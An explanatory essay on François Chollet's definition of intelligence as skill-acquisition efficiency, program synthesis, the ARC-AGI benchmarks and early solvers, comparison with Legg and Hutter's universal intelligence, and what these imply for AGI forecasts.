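# Skill-acquisition efficiency and program search as requirements for general intelligence

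## What skill, generalization and program search mean, and why AI forecasts depend on them

Skill-acquisition efficiency is a measure of intelligence that the computer scientist François Chollet proposed in 2019 while at Google. It rates a system by how much new skill it gains, relative to the prior knowledge and experience it uses, on tasks that require generalization. Chollet published an accompanying set of puzzles, the first of what are now three ARC-AGI benchmarks. He has since argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a machine with the breadth of human intelligence, requires combining deep learning with program synthesis. Deep learning extracts patterns from large amounts of data, and program synthesis automatically searches for programs that explain a few examples.

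Many forecasters predict when AGI will arrive by projecting the growth of computing power to the point where there will be enough of it. If Chollet is right, there may be plenty of computing power but no AGI until somebody finds a missing method.

### How current systems learn

A neural network is a program built from layers of simple units. Each unit combines the numbers it receives and passes a result to the next layer, and each connection has a strength, called a weight. During training, an algorithm repeatedly measures the network's errors and adjusts the weights to reduce those errors. Deep learning means training networks with many layers. The network learns the intermediate steps during training, so nobody has to write them by hand. In an image network, for example, the early layers may come to detect edges and the later ones faces, according to the *International AI Safety Report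 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts.

A large language model is a large neural network that produces text piece by piece. Developers first pretrain it on billions or trillions of examples, usually by having it predict what comes next in a passage. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it gives the model broad knowledge. Reinforcement learning usually follows, in which the model produces answers and training strengthens whatever led to rewarded answers and weakens whatever led to penalised ones. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answers, so no human has to judge them.

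Test-time compute is the computation a model uses on a problem after training. Reasoning models use a great deal of it. They are language models trained with reinforcement learning to write out long working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, progress during 2025 came increasingly from test-time compute and training after the pretraining stage, and less from making models bigger.

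### Skill without generalization

Chess shows why Chollet distrusts skill as a measure of intelligence. In the 1970s, many researchers expected that a champion chess program would need general planning, learning and reasoning abilities, since human champions need them. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching through moves, and its builders had learned little beyond how to make a chess program. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well has shown an ability to learn. The same inference fails for a machine because its makers can supply the skill. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, says engineers can "buy" skill by writing their own knowledge into the system or by continuing to add training data.

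His limiting case is a lookup table that stores situations with the right response to each. For a new situation, it returns the response stored for the nearest match. With enough stored situations, the table could master any video game. But its ability to generalize, meaning to handle situations unlike earlier ones, never improves, because it depends entirely on the fixed rule for deciding which situations are near each other.

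OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, came close to this. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found strategies that reliably beat it. Chollet judged that the deep-learning systems of 2019 were conceptually similar to the lookup table. Whether that is true of later systems is an empirical question.

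### Program synthesis in miniature

Program synthesis treats learning as a search for a rule that a computer can run. For example, the learner might be given three pairs of number lists, each with an input and the output the rule should produce. The search needs a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language suited to one kind of problem. The DSL in this example has four operations: *reverse* the list, *sort* it in ascending order, *drop* its first number, and *double* every number.

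The simplest search tries short programs first. Of the four one-step programs, *reverse*, *sort* and *double* fail on the first pair, while *drop* passes it and fails on the second. Of the sixteen two-step programs, fourteen fail on the first pair. The table shows the three programs that passed the first pair.

| Input | Required output | *drop* | *drop*, then *sort* | *sort*, then *drop* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
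| 1 2 3 | 2 3 | 2 3 | 2 3 | 2 3 |
| 1 5 4 | 4 5 | 5 4 | 4 5 | 4 5 |
| 6 2 9 | 6 9 | 2 9 | 2 9 | 6 9 |

The program *sort*, then *drop* is the only one that fits all three pairs. It removes the smallest number from a list of any length and puts the rest in order, so 8 3 5 1 becomes 3 5 8. A nearest-match table holding the same three pairs could only return one of its three stored outputs, and all three would be wrong for this list.

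The example makes the method look better than it is, for two reasons. First, someone chose those four operations, and the search would have run forever if *sort* had been missing. A DSL is itself prior knowledge, which Chollet's measure counts against a system. Second, the number of programs multiplies by four with every added step, so there are about a million programs of ten steps and about a trillion of twenty. The number grows even faster in useful languages, which have far more than four operations.

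Researchers use deep learning to manage this explosion. Chaudhuri's *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* surveys ways of combining deep learning with program search, of which the best established is neural-guided search. A neural network is trained on many solved problems to assign probabilities to programs from a new set of examples, and the search then tries the more likely programs first. In the toy case, every output is in ascending order and one item shorter than its input. A network that detected this pattern would give *sort* and *drop* higher probabilities. Those two operations alone give six programs of one or two steps instead of twenty, and about a thousand of ten steps instead of a million. The method still works if the network is wrong fairly often, because running a candidate program on the examples exposes the mistake.

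### Two definitions of AGI

The best-known definition of AGI is economic. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company's April 2026 statement of principles gives AGI less weight, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

ARC Prize, the organisation that runs Chollet's benchmarks, currently defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". On its page *ARC-AGI Series*, it calls the economic definition a useful goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence.

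A system could satisfy OpenAI's definition and fail ARC Prize's. Suppose a company gathers millions of worked examples from each of the thousand occupations that account for most wages, and trains a model that beats human workers in nearly all of them. Then a government introduces a new kind of tax. A human accountant can do the job after reading the guidance and working through a dozen cases, but the model needs another million examples. It still outperforms people at most valuable work, but it learns far less efficiently than they do. The reverse is also possible, because a machine that learned as fast as a person would do almost no work if it had learned nothing so far and was very expensive to run.

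A fair objection to the tax example is that real jobs change all the time. A system that cannot adapt might never outperform people at most of them, or might not do so for long, and then the two definitions would cover mostly the same machines. How much the definitions differ in practice depends on how much of the economy is routine and how cheaply developers can retrain their systems. In 2019, Chollet doubted that simply collecting huge amounts of data would work for a job such as driving, and cited a finding that 30 million training situations had not been enough.

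Forecasts vary greatly with the definition used. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median respondent gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. Another question asked about the full automation of labour, which sounds similar but also requires businesses to deploy the machines. The median date for that was 2116, 69 years later.

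Claims that AGI has already arrived have the same problem. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought so. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man named a definition or a test. ARC Prize, which had a definition, declined to call GPT-6 Astra AGI even though the model had needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of the levels in a set of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's reason, given in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, is that the games have fixed rules and goals and are much simpler than the real world.

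### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who discuss Chollet's views often run three claims together.

- **Claim A:** general intelligence is efficiency at acquiring skills.
- **Claim B:** reaching general intelligence requires program search joined to deep learning.
- **Claim C:** AGI will arrive by some date, or with some probability by that date.

Claim A is a definition, so no benchmark result can refute it. It should be judged by whether it classifies systems sensibly and guides research well. Claim B is about engineering, and a single machine that learned as efficiently as a person without any program search could refute it. Claim C is a forecast, which later events will confirm or refute.

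One can accept the definition without accepting the engineering claim. The 2019 paper, for example, left open the possibility that methods derived from deep learning might one day generalize more strongly. It required only that researchers show this by measuring generalization rather than pointing to high skill. The engineering claim also doesn't imply a particular date. Even if program search and deep learning must be combined, that could take thirty years, or engineers could already have done it.

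That last possibility remains open because "program search" is loosely defined. Chaudhuri considers language-model agents to be doing neurosymbolic program synthesis when they write code, run it and use the results to guide the next attempt. On this broad reading, claim B describes ordinary commercial products and gives no reason to expect a delay. A stricter reading requires the system to search systematically through a space of programs, guided by a neural network. On that reading, the combination may still be mostly in the future. An argument that uses claim B to support a late date therefore needs to specify which reading it uses.

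### Forecasting from computing power, and forecasting around a missing idea

A compute-based forecast first projects how much computing power developers will have, then converts that into capability. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) makes the projection by multiplying three yearly growth rates. Each year, the computation that hardware provides per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5, spending on hardware grows by a factor of about 2.5, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about three. The product is 11.25, which the paper rounds down to ten and uses as the yearly growth factor for what it calls effective compute. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion, though each factor is uncertain and the errors compound.

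Converting compute into capability is harder. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) merges many tests into one capability scale and finds that, among models trained by the same recipe, each tenfold increase in training compute adds roughly the same amount of capability. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) instead assumes a function that turns effective compute into the length of task an AI system can complete. Older models used the human brain as the yardstick. The analyst Ajeya Cotra published the best known of these in 2020, with a median date for AGI around 2050. Later analyses with updated trends moved the estimates from such models to around 2030. Sarma and colleagues note that these models are weak because they assume, without demonstrating it, that matching the brain's computation yields AGI.

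When a forecaster assumes that AGI will arrive at some threshold of effective compute, a large error in that threshold changes the forecast date relatively little. If AGI takes 1,000 times today's effective compute, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, AGI is three years away. If the threshold is ten times higher, AGI is four years away.

These models represent new ideas as a smooth multiplier. In the time-horizon model, algorithms improve at a rate that depends on how much computing power researchers spend on experiments, adjusted for ideas getting harder to find. But the multiplier may not measure ideas at all. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many of the measured gains in efficiency depend on scale, so growing computing budgets may account for the trend more than a steady supply of inventions does. Extending the trend therefore doesn't show that any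 particular missing invention will arrive.

An idea-gated forecast assumes that AGI needs such an invention as well as enough computing power, so it cannot arrive until both exist. Progress towards the invention may produce no trend to extrapolate, so the forecaster has to guess at a rate of discovery. If the chance of discovery is 5% in any given year, the cumulative chance takes between 13 and 14 years to reach 50%. If it is 20%, that takes just over three years. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on a number that nobody can measure, which is a serious weakness.

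Claims A and B, if true, weaken forecasts that extrapolate AI capability from computing power. Claim A casts doubt on the conversion from compute to capability. Capability scales rest on benchmark scores, which developers can raise by adding data and built-in knowledge, so the capability curve could climb steadily without any gain in learning efficiency. But learning efficiency might itself rise with computing power, in which case a compute-based forecast would only need a better scale. Claim B is a stronger objection because, if the systems behind the curve lack a necessary ingredient, extending the curve cannot show when AGI will arrive. This argument also assumes that nobody has yet built the required combination well enough.

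These outlooks lead to quite different dates for AGI. In the summary by Sarma and colleagues, people who expect scaling to suffice place AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Those who expect to need a few targeted innovations, such as better integration of symbolic reasoning with neural networks, say the mid-2030s to the 2040s. Those who think deep learning faces fundamental limits say the 2050s or later. These are rough sketches from a review that language models largely drafted and researchers checked. They also predate the strongest models of 2026.

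Computing power may also help produce new ideas. According to Genewein and colleagues, recent AI systems have produced a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and, in a single batch, hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. Systems that can do this might also find the missing method, or speed up the people looking for it. Some sceptics reply that inventing a new architecture takes conceptual leaps that current systems cannot reliably make. A forecaster who accepts claim B but disagrees with those sceptics could reasonably move from 5% a year to 20%, and would then expect AGI about as soon as the people who think scaling is enough.

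## Intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills: the 2019 definition

Developers can raise a system's skill with training data or their own knowledge, so Chollet designed his 2019 measure to adjust for the system's priors (what it knows before it meets a task) and its experience (what it then learns from the task). The measure also adjusts for generalization difficulty, which is how far the test goes beyond the training.

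### Levels of generalization

A situation can be new to a system but not to its developers. Chollet calls generalization *system-centric* if the situation is new to the system, and *developer-aware* if it is new to the developers too. Most positions in Deep Blue's match against Kasparov were new to the machine, but its builders knew the rules of chess and had written a search that worked from any legal position, so no position was new in kind to them. Only developer-aware generalization shows that the ability belongs to the machine, so Chollet based his measure on it.

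He then distinguished four levels.

| Level | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Situations its builders have worked out completely | A noughts-and-crosses program that runs through every possible game |
| Local | New cases of a familiar kind, after dense training | A classifier that tells cats from dogs in new photographs |
| Broad | Unforeseen situations across a wide category of related tasks | A robot that can make coffee in a kitchen it has never entered |
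| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones | Human beings |

Chollet placed the deep learning of 2019 at the local level of generalization and thought that no machine had reached the broad level. More training data can produce local generalization, but it doesn't help with situations that nobody thought to include in the data.

The boundaries between the levels are vague because no rule sets how different two tasks must be to belong to different categories. Today's reasoning models seem to fall between local and broad. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), they can adapt to tasks further from their training data but still need extensive knowledge of the domain.

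### Tasks, systems and skill programs

Chollet formalizes the definition by separating the thing that learns from the thing that performs. A *task* produces situations, receives responses, and returns a score and some feedback. An *intelligent system* doesn't respond to situations directly, but writes a *skill program*, a fixed piece of software that responds in its place.

Training runs in a loop. The system writes a skill program, the program responds to a situation, and the task returns feedback. The system then updates itself and writes another program. When training ends, the system writes a final program, which responds to the evaluation situations without the system's involvement. That program's score is the skill. The *curriculum* is the whole sequence of situations, responses and feedback during training.

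This definition attributes skill to a program and intelligence to the system that produced it. Deep Blue was a skill program, and the intelligent system that produced it was a team of engineers at IBM. Modern language models are harder to divide this way, because a model that works through a problem at test time is still adapting while it performs. Anyone applying the definition to them has to decide which part is the intelligent system and which is the skill program.

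### Measuring information

Chollet uses algorithmic complexity to measure priors, experience and difficulty in a common unit. The algorithmic complexity of an object, written H, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Legg and Hutter (2007) call this quantity Kolmogorov complexity in *Universal Intelligence*. They explain that a string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a long random string has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string will print it.

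The relative version, H(a | b), is the length of the shortest program that produces *a* when given *b* as input. It is close to zero if *b* contains *a*, and close to H(a) if *b* is irrelevant.

The formulas use two particular skill programs. *Sol* is the shortest program that reaches a required level of skill in the evaluation. *TrainSol* is the shortest program that performs optimally on the training situations. IS₀ is the intelligent system before training begins. Generalization difficulty is then:

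GD = H(Sol | TrainSol, IS₀) / H(Sol)

This is the share of the solution that is still missing once you have the best short account of the training data and everything built into the system. The formula gives the share left unexplained, although Chollet describes it as the share that the training solution explains. A simpler version, the system-centric difficulty, omits IS₀.

In the earlier list puzzle, the answer is *sort*, then *drop*. With four operations to choose from, naming one takes two bits, so the answer is four bits long, ignoring the bits needed to mark where a program ends. If a learner that knows only the language sees just the first pair, in which 1 2 3 becomes 2 3, the shortest program that fits is *drop*. Turning that into the right answer means adding *sort*, which takes two more bits, so the generalization difficulty is 2/4, or 0.5. If the learner sees all three pairs, the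 shortest program that fits is already the right answer, and the difficulty is zero.

Priors are the share of the solution already present in the system at the start:

P = [H(Sol) − H(Sol | IS₀)] / H(Sol)

Knowledge counts as a prior for a task only if it is relevant to that task. A system that contains an encyclopedia has no more priors for the list puzzle than one that doesn't, unless something in the encyclopedia brings it closer to the solution (*sort*, then *drop*).

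Experience adds up what each item of training data could teach the system at the moment it arrives:

E = Σ [H(Sol | ISₜ) − H(Sol | ISₜ, dataₜ)] / H(Sol)

Here ISₜ is the system at step *t*, dataₜ is what it receives at that step, and the sum runs over the steps of the curriculum. In the list puzzle, a learner that considers only two-step programs starts with sixteen candidates, which is four bits of uncertainty. The first pair leaves two candidates, so it supplies three bits. The second pair eliminates neither, so it supplies no bits, and the third supplies the last bit. Experience is therefore 4/4, or 1.

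The amount of data a learner sees can thus differ greatly from its amount of experience. The useless second pair adds nothing to the total. But if the learner forgot the first pair and had to see it again, that would add another three bits and raise its experience to 1.75. Total experience has no upper limit, so a wasteful learner can accumulate many times the information in the solution.

### The full formula

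Chollet combines these quantities into one score:

I = Avg [ ω · θ · Σ Pr(C) · GD / (P + E) ]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| I | Intelligence of the system over the chosen scope of tasks |
| Avg | The average over every task in that scope |
| ω | The value someone places on skill at the task, which also puts scores from different tasks on a common scale |
| θ | The level of skill required |
| C | A curriculum; the sum covers every curriculum that brings the system to θ |
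| Pr(C) | The probability of that curriculum |
| GD | Generalization difficulty of the task for this system under that curriculum |
| P | Priors |
| E | Experience under that curriculum |

The score depends mostly on the ratio at the end of the formula, where P + E is all the relevant information the system has had, whether from its makers or from training. A system scores well if it reaches the required skill on tasks that go far beyond their training data, after receiving little information about them. In a second version of the formula, θ is the best skill the system can reach rather than a level fixed in advance.

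Suppose two learners reach the same skill level on a task whose shortest solution is 1,000 bits long. The task's generalization difficulty is 0.4, so 400 of those bits are missing from the training solution and from the learners' built-in knowledge. Both learners have priors of 0.2, or 200 bits. The quick learner takes another 200 bits from training and the slow learner takes 600, so their experience values are 0.2 and 0.6.

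- Quick learner: 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.2) = 1.0
- Slow learner: 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.5

If this is the only task in scope and each learner has only one possible curriculum, the quick learner is twice as intelligent. Neither received the full 1,000 bits, so each must have reached the threshold with a program other than the shortest one.

The example overstates the slow learner's score because it holds generalization difficulty fixed. More training data usually brings the training solution closer to the real one. If the slow learner's extra data reduced the difficulty to 0.1, its ratio would be 0.1 / 0.8, or 0.125, and the gap between the learners would be eightfold. The formula therefore penalises bulk data both for the quantity of information and for making the test less novel.

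Under the 2019 definition, Deep Blue's intelligence at chess is about zero, however well it plays. Its makers built in the whole solution, so P is about 1 and GD is about 0.

### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

The measure that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published twelve years earlier also ranks Deep Blue very low, though for a different reason. They describe intelligence as a general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that sends an agent observations and rewards in response to its actions. Their formula is:

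Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Υ is the universal intelligence of an agent π. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, which the definition caps at 1. The sum covers every environment a computer could simulate. K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, and the term 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe than another counts for 1/1,024 as much.

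Chess is only one moderately complex environment in that sum, and Deep Blue gets little reward in the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward, because that learner gets some reward in almost every environment. They point out that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers rebuilt it.

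Both definitions reward breadth, but universal intelligence places no limit on what an agent's makers may build in. A machine that contained the best strategy for each of the billion simplest environments would do extremely well on Legg and Hutter's measure, since those environments carry much of the weight. It would get almost no credit for them under Chollet's formula, because its builders had supplied the strategies in advance.

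Legg and Hutter considered adding limited resources to the definition and judged this "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if a rat had human-level learning and problem-solving abilities, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. This is a good argument against counting computing power, but Chollet's formula counts information. People tend to think a student who masters algebra in ten lessons is quicker than one who needs thirty. Legg and Hutter's own measure also favours the quicker student, since an agent that learns slowly misses early rewards, and they call such quick learning "data efficient". Chollet did note that one could extend his measure to computation, time, energy or risk.

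The two definitions differ more sharply on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Given the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, an intelligent person predicts 10. Legg and Hutter give a polynomial that also fits those four numbers but predicts 58, and they weight their environments so that agents that prefer the simpler rule do better on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor, although it welcomes their attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions across many environments.

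In Chollet's formula, a task contributes nothing if the simplest program that fits the training data is also the right answer, because the task's generalization difficulty is then zero. He defends this by arguing that intelligence is more than fitting a curve to known points, since an intelligent system has to prepare for situations its data don't cover. But finding the simplest program can take an enormous search, and the formula, taken literally, gives no credit for that search because it measures information, not computation. This is odd given that Chollet favours program search, and it suggests treating the formula as a guide to what matters rather than an exact scoring rule.

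### Computing the measure

Nobody can calculate a score from either formula for a realistic task. To establish an object's complexity, one must show that no shorter program produces it, but some shorter programs run forever, and no general method can identify all of them. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe universal intelligence as only asymptotically computable. A calculation can get closer and closer to the true value, but no one can know when it has reached that value.

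The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in, and switching languages can add a fixed number of bits. This hardly matters for a solution of a million bits, but an extra twenty bits could completely change the generalization difficulty of a short puzzle. In Legg and Hutter's formula, twenty bits would change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million, though they expect the number of added bits to be small for reasonable choices of language.

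Chollet accepted that a practical test would need a computable approximation. Legg and Hutter defended the use of an uncomputable ideal by comparing it to randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, a property nobody can fully check, and then test real sequences for as many regularities as they can. If they defined randomness as passing a fixed set of tests, someone could construct an obviously regular sequence that passed. The same argument applies to intelligence, where developers have a strong motive to build systems that pass whatever tests define it.

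The ARC Prize Foundation has since applied a rough version of the complexity idea. When its designers made games for the third ARC-AGI benchmark, they considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together. The test is lenient because it mainly catches pairs in which the second game requires almost nothing new. If each solution ran to 1,000 lines, for example, a combined program would have to fit into 1,000 lines for the games to count as too similar.

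The Foundation replaced the formula with a score that compares the number of moves an agent needs with a human baseline. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its report on the previous year's competition, predicted that this would allow the first formal comparison of human and AI learning efficiency. So for more than six years after Chollet published the definition, claims that AI was less efficient than people by his standard rested on informed judgement rather than measurement.

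### Choosing the tasks and the priors

The formula leaves the scope and the weights ω open, and Chollet says that the value placed on each task is subjective. Two evaluators could therefore agree on every fact about two systems and still rank them in opposite orders. If one system is efficient at learning languages and the other at learning spatial puzzles, the weights determine which is more intelligent. Legg and Hutter avoid this choice by basing the weights on simplicity, but their measure then depends on Occam's razor and on the choice of programming language.

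Chollet argues that AI research should "benchmark progress specifically against human intelligence (which is itself highly specialized)". He supports this with the no-free-lunch theorem, which holds that all learning algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. An algorithm can do better on some problems only by doing worse on others, so intelligence is always limited to a range of problems. People, for instance, are very good at finding a short route through a set of points but poor at finding the longest one.

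The theorem doesn't refute Legg and Hutter, because it relies on giving every problem equal weight, which they don't do. They suspect that people might not score especially well on their scale, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from human senses. They see this as a reason to avoid human-centred tests. Chollet draws the opposite conclusion, that a universal scale would measure something other than what people want from AGI.

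Using people as the reference also means choosing human-like priors. Chollet wants tests to assume only core knowledge, the basic notions of objects, counting, geometry and goals that people have very early in life. The blog post *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* (2022) questions whether AI needs such priors, and whether "priors" describe human minds well. Chollet's formula can still hold if "priors" describe human minds poorly, because it requires only that a system have some initial state that makes the solution easier to describe. As for whether AI needs human-like priors, the tests assume them to make the comparison with people fair. A machine with quite different built-in knowledge might still be an excellent learner, but a test built on core knowledge would tend to underrate it.

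*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that Chollet's approach may tie AGI so closely to one class of abstract puzzle that the test measures aptitude for those puzzles rather than general intelligence. This criticism applies more to the ARC benchmarks than to the definition, which can cover accountancy or cookery as easily as coloured grids. It also weakens any forecast that treats a high ARC score as the arrival of AGI.

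ARC Prize also states the definition as matching the learning efficiency of humans, which makes human tasks the scope and human performance the standard. But the version that requires a machine to acquire *any* skill a human can is stricter than Chollet's formula, which takes an average. A system could learn twice as efficiently as people at most things and a tenth as efficiently at a few, and still average above the human level. It would count as AGI by the average but not by the stricter version, which might not be met for years.

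### Whether fast learning is intelligence

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, objects that children learn better than adults, so a definition based on learning efficiency implies that intelligence declines with age. This objection is weaker than it looks, because Chollet is trying to measure something close to what psychologists call fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Psychologists generally find that this ability declines through adulthood while stored knowledge continues to grow. Still, most people would hesitate to call a ten-year-old more intelligent than an experienced surgeon, and anyone who uses "intelligence" in the everyday sense will find Chollet's definition too narrow.

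Chen also argues that the definition would make AI systems far more intelligent than people, because they can memorise hundreds of thousands of items in a short time. This confuses speed with efficiency. Chollet's formula has no term for time, and it penalises memorising a large body of data. Chen is also wrong that the definition assumes unlimited data and computing power, since data appears in the formula's denominator.

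His point about learning curves is harder to dismiss. A student who learns quickly at first may slow down near mastery and be overtaken by one who started slowly. Chollet's formula handles this by fixing a skill level θ, but the ranking then depends on the level chosen. Suppose that on a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.4 and priors of 0.2, the fast starter needs experience of 0.2 to become competent and 1.8 to become expert, while the slow starter needs 0.6 to reach either level. The fast starter's efficiency is 1.0 at the lower level and 0.2 at the higher one, compared with 0.5 at both for the slow starter. Anyone claiming that machines learn as efficiently as people should therefore specify how skilled the machines have to become.

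*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. Accepting this much is enough for most of Chollet's purposes, since a machine that lacked this efficiency would fall short of human ability in an important way.

### Where to count pretraining

Under the formula, an evaluator can count a language model's pretraining either as priors, by treating the pretrained model as the initial system, or as experience, by starting from the untrained network.

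Suppose a language model and a program of hand-written rules take the same test. Each starts with 600 of the 1,000 relevant bits and gains another 200 from the test's examples, and the generalization difficulty is 0.2 for both. If counting starts at the test, both score 0.2 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.25. If counting starts before pretraining, the language model's priors fall to about zero, but its experience also includes all the relevant information it met during pretraining, counted again each time it failed to absorb it. If that comes to 5,000 bits, the model's experience is 5.2. With the same generalization difficulty, its score falls to about 0.04, while the hand-written program still scores 0.25.

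The same question arises for humans. An adult tested on a new puzzle has had decades of experience, and evolution shaped the brain before that. Chollet sees evolution as a low-bandwidth source of priors that can pass on only limited knowledge, so people cannot have inherited detailed solutions to modern tasks. Birth is therefore a sensible starting point for a human, and the untrained network is a comparable one for a model. He seems to regard the knowledge in language models as skill that developers gave them through training data, and in a 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast he described the models as a "big interpolative memory".

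His main reply is to choose tasks for which the answer hardly matters. The formula counts only relevant information, so if a task requires nothing beyond core knowledge, neither an adult's education nor a model's pretraining should add much to P or E. The ARC puzzles he proposed in the same paper are designed this way. The approach works in principle, but only while developers don't train on large numbers of similar tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a model can generate new tasks of the same kind, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, until its training covers the range of possible tasks so densely that it barely needs to adapt during the test. The Foundation believes this happened with the first two benchmarks, whether or not developers intended it.

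The right starting point depends on the question. An employer who wants to know how quickly a finished model will pick up a new job should start counting on the first day of the job, and by that count a model that learns a new procedure from three examples is already about as efficient as a person. A researcher who wants to know whether a training method learns as people do should start before pretraining, in which case the same model may have used thousands of times more information than a human sees in a lifetime. Two forecasters could therefore both adopt Chollet's definition, agree about what current systems can do, and still disagree by decades about when a machine will satisfy it.

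## The first ARC puzzles and the first program searchers, 2019 to 2023

Chollet's 2019 paper also introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, a set of 1,000 puzzles called tasks. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average, and one unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid in every pair. The test-taker then gets a new input grid and has to build the output grid from scratch and choose its height and width. Grids range from 1×1 to 30×30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours.

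A single wrong cell in the output grid fails the task. There are 10^900 ways to fill a 30×30 grid, so guessing is hopeless. The original rules allowed three attempts at each test grid. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues report in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) that the current rules allow two.

ARC tasks assume only core knowledge. This includes recognising objects, even partly hidden ones, and expecting them to interact on contact. It also includes counting to about ten, simple geometry such as symmetry and containment, and the idea of a process with a goal, such as a line finding its way around obstacles. No task requires language or facts about the world.

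Chollet published 400 training tasks and 400 harder evaluation tasks, and kept 200 hidden so that nobody could write solutions to them in advance. Competition entrants submit code that runs offline on a private set of 100 tasks. In 2024, the organisers added a semi-private set of 100 for testing commercial models. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that this design leaked information about the private tasks, because four competitions reused the same 100 and gave entrants an estimated 10,000 scores on them. Each score reveals very little, but entrants could use thousands of them to tune their programs to those tasks.

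### Solving one task

In one of the public tasks, each input grid contains several small shapes on a black background, and the output is a small grid containing one of them. The rule that fits every pair is to pick the shape that appears most often. Before finding it, a person might guess that the rule picks the largest or the topmost shape, and reject each guess when a pair contradicts it.

Bober-Irizar and Banerjee (2024), in *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning*, designed a DSL for ARC called PeARL, in which this rule takes two operations:

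`pickcommon(split8(grid))`

The operation *split8* cuts the grid into separate objects, counting cells as joined if they touch at a side or a corner. Then *pickcommon* returns the object with the most copies. PeARL has 77 operations, so there are at most 5,929 two-step programs, and a computer can try them all almost instantly. But this solution depends heavily on the idea of an object, which people use without noticing and which a programmer had to write into *split8* by hand.

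### The winner of the 2020 contest

Chollet's paper sketched a solver that would search a DSL for programs that fit the demonstration pairs and submit the answers from the best three. He thought writing a DSL that could express every solution would be hard, and that solving this problem was critical to progress in AI. The first ARC competition ran in 2020 on Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests. It offered $20,000 in prizes and attracted 913 teams, according to *ARC-AGI-3*.

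The winner, Johan Sokrates Wind, wrote 42 grid operations, such as cropping a grid or filling the inside of a shape. Counting variants separately, such as erasing each of the ten colours, gives 142. His program applies each operation to all of a task's input grids at once, including the test grid, then applies each operation to the results, up to four steps deep. It stores identical results only once, so turning a grid upside down twice returns to the original grid instead of creating a new branch. It can store up to ten million results.

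If a stored result matches all the demonstration outputs, it already contains a candidate answer for the test grid. If none matches, a second routine overlays several partial results to get as close as possible. The program then ranks its solutions by complexity and submits three.

Wind's program solved 20.6% of the private tasks without machine learning. Much of that skill came from Wind himself. *Graphs, Constraints, and Search for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2022) points out that he had solved 200 public tasks by hand before writing the program's operations. When Bober-Irizar and Banerjee ran the program on the public tasks, it solved 52% of the training set and 40% of the evaluation set. Its score on the private tasks, which Wind had never seen, was about half its score on the public evaluation set, although the private tasks also seem somewhat harder.

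On 31 tasks about moving objects, the program found rules that fitted the demonstrations in 21 cases, but only 15 of those rules gave the right test answer. It stored about 2.2 million results on average for each success. A rival program that searched over objects instead of cells needed roughly a thousandth as many.

The second-placed program scored 19% and had a similar weakness. It had solved a task in which every object moves to a red boundary, but when *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks* (2022) tested it on new tasks built around the concept of a boundary, it solved 8% of them.

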